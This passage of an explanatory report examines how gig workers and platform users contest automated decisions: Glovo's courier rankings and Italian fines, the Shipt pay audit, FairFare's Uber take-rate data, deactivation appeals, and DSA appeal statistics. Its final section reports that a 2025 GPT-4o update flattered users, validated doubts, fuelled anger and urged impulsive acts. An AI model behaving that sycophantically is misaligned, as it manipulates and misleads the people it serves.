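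The excellence score did affect their work. In Florence, 45 per cent of it came from the number of deliveries, 33 per cent from customers' feedback, 17 per cent from work at busy times and 5 per cent from turning up for booked shifts. Glovo then stretched the scores to fill a scale from 0 to 5 within each city. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a courier with 4.1 ended up with 0.5:

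5 × (4.1 − 4) ÷ (5 − 4) = 0.5

Stretching the scores did not change the couriers' order on any single measure, but it could turn a small difference in customer feedback into a large one in the combined score. Couriers could complain about bad feedback, but they had little to base a complaint on because they could not see which customer or order the feedback came from. In Rome and Milan, some shifts filled up every day, and couriers with low scores lost the chance to work them.

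Glovo's ranking closely resembled the one Deliveroo had dropped in 2020, although Glovo's couriers could cancel without penalty until a minute before a shift. In November 2023 a labour court in Palermo ruled that three of its four criteria were discriminatory: the number of deliveries, work at busy times and missed shifts. The Bologna ruling against Deliveroo's ranking came almost three years earlier, but it bound only Deliveroo.

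### Did the first fine change anything?

The authority issued its second decision on 13 November 2024. QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian professional news service, reports a fine of €5 million, or roughly €140 per courier, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Several findings repeated those of 2021.

| Subject | 2021 decision on Foodinho | 2024 decision on Foodinho |
|---|---|---|
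| Excellence score | Too few safeguards against automated decisions | Still too few safeguards |
| Information for couriers | Inadequate | Incomplete and contradictory |
| Storage of data | Too long | Too long, up to ten years for some data |
| Removing and blocking accounts | Not covered | Automated in at least some cases, without safeguards |
| Face recognition | Not yet in use | No legal basis |

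Foodinho called the second inquiry a "photocopy" of the first and argued that the authority could not punish it twice for the same conduct. The authority replied that it was examining a later period and several new practices. Foodinho's objection was a legal defence, but it also suggests that the company saw much of the first case repeated in the second.

The repeated findings show that the 2021 decision did not bring the ranking into line with the law. They are less clear evidence of whether fines work, because the annulment of that decision was in force throughout the inspections of December 2022 to July 2023. The period after the Supreme Court's judgment provides clearer evidence, because the excellence score still lacked the safeguards the law required when the authority issued its second decision more than a year later.

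Foodinho also maintained that people, not software, decided to remove couriers, and submitted an expert report as evidence. The experts had searched only for removals linked to an operator's email address, so they left out any the system had made by itself. They also counted 3,768 removals between March and 20 December 2022, while the inspectors' figure for the whole year implied nearly 40 per cent more per day. The higher rate weakened the report's argument that the workload was low enough for staff to have reviewed each case, as did the tens of thousands of blocks, which added to that workload.

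The raw records also contradicted Foodinho's statement that it never deactivated couriers for refusing orders. The reasons staff had entered for disconnecting accounts included "reassignments", the company's term for refusing an order or giving it up after accepting it. Foodinho said this category was not used in Italy, and removed it from its systems in February 2024.

The face recognition checks had a clearer malfunction. Bugs closed the app during the check, and the system recorded each interruption as a failed attempt, which could block a courier's account without justification. Foodinho suspended the checks in July 2022, began testing them again in February 2023 and later restored them across Italy.

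The 2024 decision prohibited these checks. Foodinho also had to delete the face data within 30 days, according to Centro Diritti Umani, Università di Padova. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the company also had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback and comply with Italian rules on monitoring workers remotely.

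Foodinho made some smaller corrections during the second inquiry. Besides deleting the fixed rating, it stopped Glovo staff in other countries from seeing Italian couriers on a live map. It also drafted new messages for removed couriers, including one for use after accidents. But when the authority issued its decision, more than two years after Galassi's death, Foodinho had not started using the messages, and they existed only in English.

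The company decided not to contest the decision and to pay a reduced fine. It also offered to help develop a data protection standard for the industry. It asked for more time to make the changes because they were technically complex, and the authority gave it another 90 days.

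## Shipt shoppers and American drivers who pooled their own pay records

Shipt, an American grocery delivery service owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers, whom it calls shoppers, by a formula they could check. They got $5 for each order plus 7.5 per cent of its value, or $8.75 before tips on a $50 order. In early 2020 the company began paying some of them by a different formula, which shoppers called V2. Shipt said V2 reflected the effort an order took, including driving time and the number of items, but did not reveal how it calculated the pay.

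Many shoppers suspected a pay cut. Willy Solis, a shopper in Dallas, told Salon in July 2020 that "our worst fears are being realized". He later estimated that the change had cut hourly pay by nearly 30 per cent, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020). Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers to Be Paid by a Blackbox Algorithm Nationwide* reports that a Shipt spokesperson denied wages had suffered and said pay had "remained stable overall". Solis and Shipt could both have been right if some shoppers had lost pay while others gained. To find out, shoppers had to rely on the information the app showed them.

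### How the Shipt Calculator worked

The app displayed past orders but could not export them. Organisers among the shoppers asked colleagues for screenshots and typed each order into a spreadsheet. This took so many hours that they had no time to tell individual shoppers how their own pay had changed. In the summer of 2020 Dan Calacci of MIT began automating the work with the organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers' campaigns. Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the tool they built, the Shipt Calculator, in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*. The organisers wanted a text-message bot instead of a website because many shoppers had no desktop computer.

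A shopper texted screenshots of their pay history to a phone number. Software read the value of each order, the pay, the tip and the date, and the bot confirmed that it had received them. The software then calculated what the old formula would have paid for the same order. If the result matched the actual pay, it labelled the order as paid under the old formula, and otherwise as V2. For example, one shopper received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5.07 more:

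$5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07

Shoppers who had sent at least ten orders could text "PAY" to get a personal result. In a sample reply, the bot reported that Shipt had paid the shopper $16.99 per order on average and would have paid $17.87 if it had not changed the formula. Other commands gave the share of pay that came from tips and the average pay in the shopper's area.

The software sometimes misread a screenshot, for instance reading $16 of pay as $6. To catch such mistakes, the researchers kept only orders in which the pay and the tip added up to the recorded total. This check would not catch a misread grocery value. If the software read a $170 order as $70, the expected pay under the old formula would come out as $10.25 instead of $17.75. An ordinary order would then look like a V2 order with a $7.50 raise, so such errors would make V2 seem more generous than it was.

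### What 140 shoppers' records showed

By October 2020 the bot had received 5,684 orders from 201 shoppers. Calacci and Pentland removed suspected errors, very large orders and shoppers with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 people. V2 paid these shoppers 57 cents more per order on average than the old formula would have. But 42 per cent of them earned less, and half of this group lost at least 10 per cent. Almost a third earned more, and the remaining quarter or so presumably saw little change or had not yet moved to V2.

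Coworker.org had published early results that October in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020). The article described a database of 6,503 records from 213 shoppers, but Calacci, in *Bargaining with the algorithm*, reports the same percentages for 94 shoppers and 3,475 orders, so they probably come from the smaller group. In that analysis, 41 per cent earned less and the average gain was 99 cents. As more data came in, the share who lost pay barely changed, while the average gain fell by almost half. Coworker.org also warned that Shipt might be gradually lowering pay, because 60 per cent had earned less in the latest week, but one week is too short to establish a trend.

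Shipt had said openly that some orders would pay more under V2 and others less. The Calculator's main finding was that these differences often did not even out for individual shoppers, and the same people lost money week after week.

Coworker.org argued that if V2 were just bad at estimating effort, its random errors would have spread the losses evenly. That is a good argument against random error, but some shoppers would consistently earn less even under a formula that measured effort perfectly. A shopper whose customers ordered $200 of wine and steak from a nearby store did well on commission, and would earn less under any formula based on effort. The Calculator did not record distances or numbers of items, so the shoppers could not use it to tell such cases from unfair treatment. They had found a harmful pattern that Shipt had not disclosed, but they had no proof of a malfunction.

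Calacci and Pentland also estimated hourly pay, which organisers particularly wanted to know. They found that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips. They measured each shift from the day's first delivery to its last. This counts breaks and work for other apps, which lowers the estimate, but omits the time spent on the first order, which raises it. The researchers call the estimate rough.

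### How self-selection changes an average

Shipt's spokesperson told Modern Retail that the study seemed to come from "a very small number of self-identified individuals". The 140 shoppers were less than 0.1 per cent of a workforce of about 200,000. The recruitment method is a bigger problem than the sample size, because organisers used social media and workers' forums, where people unhappy with V2 were probably overrepresented.

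Suppose a new formula pays 600 shoppers $2 more per order and 400 shoppers $2 less. One in ten of the shoppers who are paid less sends in pay records, but only one in fifty of those who are paid more does.

| | All shoppers | Shoppers who send records |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $2 per order | 600 | 12 |
| Lose $2 per order | 400 | 40 |
| Share who lose | 40% | 77% |
| Average change per order | +$0.40 | −$1.08 |

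The sample makes an average raise look like a large cut. Recruiting more people the same way would not correct this, since 520 records from a workforce of 10,000 would give the same wrong average.

The individual comparisons are still correct. Each one compares a shopper's actual pay with what the old formula would have paid for the same order, so it does not depend on who else joined. All 40 shoppers in the sample who lost pay did lose $2 per order. In the same way, Shipt's objection casts doubt on whether 42 per cent of all its shoppers lost pay, but not on the finding that about 59 of these 140 did. If unhappy shoppers were more likely to take part, the true share was lower and the average raise was larger than 57 cents. That would support Shipt's claim about the average. Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* pointed out at the time that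 the study had not contradicted this claim. Drew Ambrogi of Coworker.org replied that a higher average was not a raise for the people whose pay Shipt had cut.

Comparing the same order under both formulas also removes the effect of differences between orders. In the Calculator's data, pay averaged $12.36 for orders under the old formula and $13.58 for V2 orders. This $1.22 gap is more than twice the 57-cent difference in the same-order comparison, probably in part because the V2 orders were larger.

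The comparison can still go wrong if shoppers choose which orders to send. Someone who photographs only the disappointing weeks will seem to have lost more than they did. The comparison could also understate losses, because Shipt shows shoppers a pay range before they accept an order. They may turn down the orders for which V2 pays badly, and these never appear in their history. The method also works only because the old formula was public.

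### FairFare and the passenger's price

Uber drivers in Colorado wanted to know the company's take rate, the share of each fare it keeps, but their trip records in the app did not include what passengers had paid. In 2023 a local drivers' union failed to get a transparency bill passed. Some organisers thought legislators had found the companies' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data. That summer the union began working with researchers on a tool that would let it collect its own data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool.

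The researchers first suggested putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter their fare. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained about this. FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves pay records from gig workers' accounts. A driver gives consent and logs in to Uber through Argyle, and FairFare then downloads the driver's past trips and checks for new ones every day. It texts the driver a short survey that asks them to guess Uber's take rate, and then shows the driver's actual average, highest and lowest rates. To test the data, members of the team ordered rides from a colleague who drove for Uber. The amounts from Argyle matched what the passenger and driver saw in their apps.

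The union recruited 45 drivers, who shared 76,625 trips from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30 per cent. It peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24 per cent in 2024. Some of this variation could reflect changes in which drivers were in the sample. The British audit compared the same drivers before and after Uber gave up fixed commissions. The researchers could not do this in Colorado because they could not establish when Uber made the change there.

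Drivers in the survey guessed that Uber kept 55 per cent, but the actual figure for these drivers was 33 per cent. If the union had pooled drivers' impressions instead of their records, it would have greatly overestimated Uber's cut.

The take rate also depends on what counts as Uber's share. The average passenger paid $24.71, the driver's base pay was $13.60 and Uber's recorded fee was $7.44. The fee was 30 per cent of the price, but the difference between the price and the driver's base pay was $11.11, or 45 per cent. Some of that difference went on items such as taxes and tolls.

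The researchers also removed trips with a negative take rate, on which Uber lost money. If Uber's cut on five trips is 40, 40, 30, 30 and −20 per cent, the average is 24 per cent, but without the last trip it is 35 per cent. FairFare's average therefore probably overstates the average for all trips. Removing these trips also makes FairFare's average harder to compare with the British audit, which included trips where Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

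Some of the narrower findings are less certain. Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber took a larger share from airport trips, but they base this on the most common take rate. The average for airport trips was 29 per cent, slightly below the overall average. More Perfect Union, a campaigning news organisation, had earlier published preliminary figures from FairFare in which the most common rate was about 53 per cent for trips at surge prices and 46 per cent for others. In the 2025 paper, these rates are about 39 and 27 per cent. A different definition of Uber's share or a different group of drivers could explain much of the drop.

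### Workers' copies and company files

Screenshots are easy to edit, and the Calculator could not check them against Shipt's systems. FairFare's records come from the driver's Uber account, which makes them much harder to fake. They also cover the driver's whole available history, so a driver can't leave out the good weeks. Files that a company releases in response to an access request have the same advantages.

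Both American tools lacked information that would have helped explain the pay they measured. Shipt's order history did not show which formula the company had used, and the researchers could infer it only because they knew the old formula. FairFare could not calculate Lyft's take rate because Lyft's records on Argyle did not contain passenger prices. The files British drivers obtained from Uber covered more of their work, including time spent waiting for trips.

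The tools also depend on features that a company can change. If Shipt removed the value of the groceries from its order history, the Calculator would stop working. FairFare needs both Uber's driver accounts and Argyle. Calacci and colleagues warn that Uber might restrict access if researchers can study its fares but not its competitors'. Redesigning an app doesn't remove the right of access under the GDPR, although a company can delay a request.

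On the other hand, collecting screenshots is fast and discreet. The Calculator opened to shoppers in mid-July 2020 and produced results by October, while the British audit took two years. Workers who make an access request have to identify themselves to the company, but shoppers could text the bot without identifying themselves to Shipt.

FairFare's drivers take a larger privacy risk because the times and places of their trips could identify them. The researchers store names separately from trips and delete a driver's data on request. They acknowledge that Argyle might resell access to the data, and that Uber could use a court order to learn who took part. Organisers said some drivers remained wary even after repeated invitations to join. Drivers who fear losing their account may be the hardest to recruit, so the sample can miss them even if they have the most to report.

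### Colorado's disclosure law

Shipt finished moving its shoppers to V2 in the autumn of 2020. Organisers called a three-day work stoppage that October and demanded the old formula back, but the company defended the new one.

Colorado's drivers had more success. In June 2024 the governor signed Senate Bill 24-75, which since February 2025 has required ride-hailing companies to show on a single screen what the passenger paid and what the driver received. A driver can now calculate the company's share of each fare without FairFare, but the law does not limit that share. Companies must also tell drivers the grounds for deactivation. From August 2026 they must report to the state twice a year, according to the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *INFO #23* (2024). The required data include deactivations and the results of drivers' requests for reconsideration, according to a summary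 on Capitol Releases.

FairFare's contribution is hard to judge. Two union organisers told the researchers that the data had helped them argue for transparency and decide what language to propose. They found individual trips with take rates of 80 per cent or more especially useful. The average of 30 per cent was less striking, and when figures did not support what members believed, organisers looked for other figures that did.

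Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. They also note that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they wrote that, according to organisers, FairFare had helped influence the bill's language and passage. In the abstract of the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), they claim only an influence on "state-level advocacy", which is about as strong a claim as two interviews can support.

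Uber sued three weeks before the disclosure rules took effect, although it had taken part in the legislative process, The Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025) reports. It argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and that the required screens would suggest that it kept everything the driver did not receive, when part of that money paid for taxes and insurance. The concern about the screens is reasonable, but Uber remains free to explain its costs. The judge refused to block the rules, partly because Uber had waited so long to sue, according to Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Uber and the state settled that November without disclosing the terms.

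Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks* reports that Uber also stopped passengers in Colorado from tipping during a trip and withdrew four rewards for drivers, including the option to work in a chosen part of Denver. Uber said it had to show the final fare before a passenger could tip. It also blamed the law for the loss of the rewards, but did not tell Westword which provisions required this. Elliott Awatt, a driver and member of the union Colorado Independent Drivers United, called the changes "strictly retaliation".

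FairFare has since spread beyond Colorado, and by late November 2024 more than 500 drivers across the country had shared over 800,000 trips. Uber's average cut is still disputed. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that the researcher Len Sherman put it above 50 per cent after studying about 50,000 trips from drivers' records, while Uber says it kept 21 per cent on average in the third quarter of 2025. Much of this gap may come from differences in how insurance and other costs are counted. The advocacy group NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025) notes that Uber stopped publishing its global take rate in 2025, which leaves outsiders with less company data for checking these figures.

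Drivers in Colorado can at least compare their fares with a competitor's terms. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Drivers Cooperative Colorado, a worker-owned ride-hailing service, guarantees drivers 80 per cent of the fare and had 1,500 drivers by August 2026.

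## Appeals against account removals and content moderation

Appeals are much more common than collections of drivers' pay records, because one person can appeal by filling in a form, while collecting records from hundreds of drivers takes an organiser, software and months of work. Social media users in the European Union appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, and most people who agree with a decision don't appeal, so it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions.

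### Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Since 26 February 2025, gig workers in Australia have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. They must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months and earn less than a set limit. A code requires the platform to give the worker its reasons and time to respond, and to provide a representative if the worker asks to discuss the decision. A deactivation that complies with the code does not count as unfair.

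The tribunal's case numbers give a rough idea of how many workers use this right. Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver, filed claim 53 of 2025 on 24 April (Fair Work Commission, *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd*, 2025). Zeeshan Khan, an Uber Eats courier, filed claim 185 on 1 August (Fair Work Commission, *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd*, 2026). If the tribunal numbers claims in order of filing, workers lodged about nine a week between those dates.

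Gopal Bandameeda's case shows how little a platform may check before it removes someone. He had delivered parcels for Amazon since March 2023. On 4 April 2025, he had an envelope that was slightly too big for the customer's mailbox. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), he testified that the front door was wide open, that he called out twice, and that a man's voice told him to drop the parcel inside. He took two or three steps in, put it on a table, photographed it and left.

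The customer, who was out, saw the photo and complained that a courier had been in the house. When asked whether anyone else was at home, the customer said "I think my mum might have been there", and later told Amazon to stop investigating. Amazon suspended Bandameeda on the morning of 7 April and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied within two hours, asked to see the picture, and gave contact details for his wife and a friend because he found it hard to write in English. Amazon contacted neither of them and sent him a final notice less than a day after suspending him.

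His written explanations were not quite consistent. In his first email he wrote that nobody had answered his calls, and the next day he wrote that the customer had told him to leave the parcel on the table. A conversation might have cleared this up. The tribunal decided that his first email was a request for a conversation, which Amazon had ignored. In December 2025 it ruled that the removal was unfair and ordered Amazon to reactivate his account and pay his lost earnings.

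Amazon had also given his "delivery history" as a reason for removing him. He had completed about 22,000 deliveries and held the company's highest rating, "Fantastic". Amazon had sent him at least 12 notices about problems such as missing parcels, but he had won appeals against six of them. The final notice did not make clear whether Amazon still counted those six. The company had also warned him in 2023 after another customer accused him of entering their property, which he denied.

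Amazon was right that Bandameeda entered the house. Its rules forbid this "under any circumstances", but couriers could reach the ten-page document containing the rule only through a link in the terms of service. The fault was a breach of the code, and a count of reversals would not distinguish this case from one in which the company had accused the wrong person.

In Khan's case, Uber Eats withheld information he needed to defend himself. A customer complained in July 2025 that he had asked if she was alone and wanted her Snapchat details. An Uber employee phoned him but would tell him only the date of the delivery. Khan had to guess which customer had complained. He described one who seemed drunk and called this person "he", so he may have been describing someone who had not complained. Uber restored his account early on 20 July and suspended it again that afternoon, citing the same complaint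 and one from 2024. The tribunal found that Uber had not followed the code.

HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that an automated process removed Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra, over an 85 per cent performance target, although he had met the target after his final warning. A three-member panel ruled in April 2026 that the removal was unfair and ordered Uber to reactivate him.

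Drivers also won reactivation in two Fair Work Commission cases, *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) and *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025). Other drivers have lost, including one whom Uber had removed after three complaints about his driving (summarised in FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant*, 2026).

These rulings don't yield a success rate, because they leave out claims that the parties settled or the worker dropped. Uber restored Hotak's account while his case was under way, then argued that the tribunal could no longer award him lost pay. The tribunal disagreed, because Uber could otherwise reactivate workers at any point and "deny meaningful redress". TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), a statement by the union that ran the case, quotes this passage. If a driver accepts reactivation and withdraws the claim,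 no ruling records that the company reversed its decision.

### Washington's driver resource centre

Washington State's labour department has contracted Drivers Union to run a resource centre that represents drivers in appeals when they lose access to a ride-hailing app for three or more consecutive days (Washington State L&I, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*). Peter Kuel, the union's president, said that drivers who had lost their accounts led the negotiations with Uber over the appeals process (Washington State L&I, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*). This kind of help should raise the rate at which drivers report errors.

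The agreement with Uber, which covers about 35,000 drivers, excludes many of the most serious accusations. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* lists sexual harassment, assault, discrimination, fraud and driving under the influence among them. So a driver removed by fraud detection software, as in the Amsterdam cases, cannot use this process even if the software is wrong, and the number of appeals at the centre does not show how often Uber wrongly flags drivers for fraud.

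### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users several ways to contest a platform's decision. When a platform restricts a post or an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and the rule behind the decision, the options for redress, and whether the platform used automated means (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Online platforms also file these statements in a public database, with personal data removed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

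The database does not reliably show which decisions software made. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported making practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, a combination they consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but labelled no database entry as fully automated. If users receive statements with the same labels, someone whose post is removed may not learn that no person looked at it.

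Article 20 lets users complain to the platform, and users filed the 165 million appeals this way. A complaint adds little if the user can't explain what the software missed. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let users explain themselves or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

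Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, usually free of charge. The platform covers the cost but does not have to follow the body's decision. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of closed cases.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 and found for the user in 88 per cent of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of these cases, the user won by default because the platform had not sent the disputed material. In the 2,907 cases it could review, Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59 per cent. This rate varied a good deal by type of dispute.

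| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left online | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted the platform to remove something. The Centre sided with about half of the users who contested a sanction against themselves.

A default decision shows only that the platform sent nothing in time. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. If they mostly send it when they expect to win, the 35 per cent figure for suspensions is too low.

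Default decisions inflate other bodies' figures too. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, the Berlin-based body that Eder and Russo work for, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings. But in 66 per cent of its decisions on restricted content, where it had expected the platform to send the material, User Rights had to rule with information missing, and complainants won nearly all of these cases. In cases with a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1 per cent of the time.

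### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer overturns. It differs from the error rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 400 of them. The reversal rate is 40 per cent. If the reviewers are accurate, at least 400 decisions were wrong, so the error rate is at least 0.4 per cent. It is higher if some wrongly treated people did not appeal.

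| Share of wrongly treated people who appealed | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.4% |
| Half | 800 | 0.8% |
| One in ten | 4,000 | 4% |

The number of removals reversed on appeal is still useful as a minimum number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that unrepresentative appeals can make this minimum much lower than the true number of errors, but not higher. The three researchers work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. In one of their examples, a platform aims for at most 3 per cent of its removals to be wrong, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. The platform has missed its target even if a third of the reversals were unjustified.

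Some reversals don't correct an error. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, for instance, or because the user has supplied new evidence. If 100 of the 400 reversals in the first example were of this kind, the minimum error rate falls to 0.3 per cent. A small number of reversals is weak evidence that a platform makes few errors, because the platform can reduce that number by rejecting more appeals without improving its decisions.

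TikTok's figures show how hard the calculation is in practice. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If all the reinstated videos were removed that quarter, and all by mistake, at least 4.8 per cent of the removals were wrong. But in its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok gave its automated moderation a precision of 97.6 per cent, so only 2.4 per cent of automated removals were wrong by that measure.

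Both figures could be right, because they cover different regions and periods. The 97.6 per cent figure also depends on how TikTok measured precision. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, describes it as the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed. If those checks were users' appeals, every mistake that nobody appealed would count as a correct decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that EU rules would allow this, because they do not define what platforms must calculate accuracy from.

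A random sample would avoid the problem. Suppose the platform in the first example picks 1,000 of its 99,000 unappealed decisions at random, and reviewers find that 20, or 2 per cent, were wrong. That suggests about 1,980 errors among the unappealed decisions. Adding the 400 reversals gives 2,380 errors, or 2.4 per cent of all decisions. Allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent, so both 0.8 and 4 per cent are unlikely. By this estimate, only about one in six wrongly treated people appealed.

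However, the reviewers have to be able to recognise an error. They can judge a deleted photo by looking at it, but they would have had to talk to Bandameeda to judge his removal. His photo showed where he had left the parcel, but not who had told him to put it there. Reviewers who misread a rule the same way the software does will also miss the resulting errors, whether they are checking a random sample or an appeal.

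### Harmful content that stays online

Appeals from sanctioned users can reveal wrongful sanctions but not violations that the software missed, because someone whose threats stay online has no reason to complain. A platform that stopped moderating would receive no such appeals. A fall in the number of reversals may therefore mean that the software has become more accurate, or only that it has become more lenient.

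Measuring leniency requires a second figure, recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches. Trujillo and colleagues show that Facebook reported a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent for the second half of 2025. On these figures, nearly all of Facebook's automated removals were correct, but its system missed almost half of the content it should have removed. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' content and 99.96 per cent for advertisements. The figure for users' content is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

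The DSA partly closes this gap by letting people who report content contest a platform's decision to leave it up. These disputes made up 39 per cent of the eligible cases at Appeals Centre Europe. Many came from organisations that look for such content. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, submitted mostly Slovak-language posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. The Centre ruled against the platform in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases it reviewed. These rulings give platforms specific failures to investigate, but the rate doesn't show how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss overall, because digiQ chose which posts to submit.

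Confirmed user reports give a minimum count of the posts a platform wrongly left up, just as reversals give a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform correctly removes 900 posts and users' reports reveal another 100 that it should have removed, it caught at most 90 per cent. The true share may be far lower, because nobody reports a post in a closed group whose members all approve of it. A platform can also dismiss most complaints. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, classed 159 of 161 appeals from people who had reported content there as invalid and rejected the other two, according to its *Report Appeals*.

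On delivery platforms, customers' complaints can reveal misconduct that the software missed. The woman who complained about Khan gave Uber information that no courier would have included in an appeal. But a complaint can be wrong about what happened or who did it, and Uber could hardly check for this while refusing to tell Khan which delivery the complaint was about.

### Correcting one case or the system

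Even when a user wins an appeal, the platform may not change its decision in that case. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two other organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out.

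The Centre found that the post that got a TikTok user in Romania suspended was not hate speech. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the "strike" from the user's record, and TikTok did both. If TikTok had restored only the post, the strike could have counted against the user in a later case, as Bandameeda's overturned notices may have counted against him.

To correct the system, a platform would also have to find out why its software wrongly removed the post and check what else it had removed for the same reason. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use rulings to adjust their software's thresholds, clarify rules and retrain moderators, but give no example of a platform that has done so. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are of limited help here because the Centre rules on individual disputes and does not comment on general policy.

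Platforms apparently sometimes undo a whole batch of automated decisions. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's records of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts the platform restored in bulk, including after withdrawing a classifier, the software that sorts posts into allowed and forbidden. The paper does not address whether appeals prompt these bulk restorations.

Retraining a filter only on successful appeals could also make it worse. Every new example would be a post the filter should not have removed, so it would learn to remove less without learning to catch the threats it missed. Engineers would also need confirmed reports of missed content, or a random sample of all posts, including those the filter did not remove.

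In Australia, each order applies to one worker's account. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the tribunal again found that Uber had told a driver too little about the allegations and had not investigated them properly. The repeated finding is some evidence that Uber ignored the earlier rulings, but the timing weakens it. Judging by their case numbers, Mansoor and Warraich had filed their claims by the time Khan did on 1 August 2025, and Hotak's ruling came only in late September. Uber's treatment of workers it removed after that ruling would be better evidence.

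HopSkipDrive, a company that drives children to school, changed a rule for all its Washington drivers. It agreed with Drivers Union on new limits for checking driving records, which took effect in October 2025. According to HopSkipDrive's *Washington State Motor Vehicle Record (MVR) Violation Policy*, the company looks back seven years for the most serious safety violations and three years for standard ones. A driver should therefore not need to appeal over an eight-year-old violation. It isn't clear that appeals led to this change, but a union that represents many removed drivers is well placed to notice when the same rule repeatedly leads to removals.

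## User complaints about ChatGPT and Claude that revealed faults tests had missed

A chatbot user who gets a bad answer usually has no decision to appeal, but can press a thumbs-down button, complain on social media or ask again. Such complaints have led OpenAI and Anthropic to faults in ChatGPT and Claude, respectively, that the companies' own tests had missed. Both companies have published post-mortems that describe what the tests showed and what users reported. These cover only faults that someone noticed and that the companies chose to write about.

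### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which OpenAI had intended.

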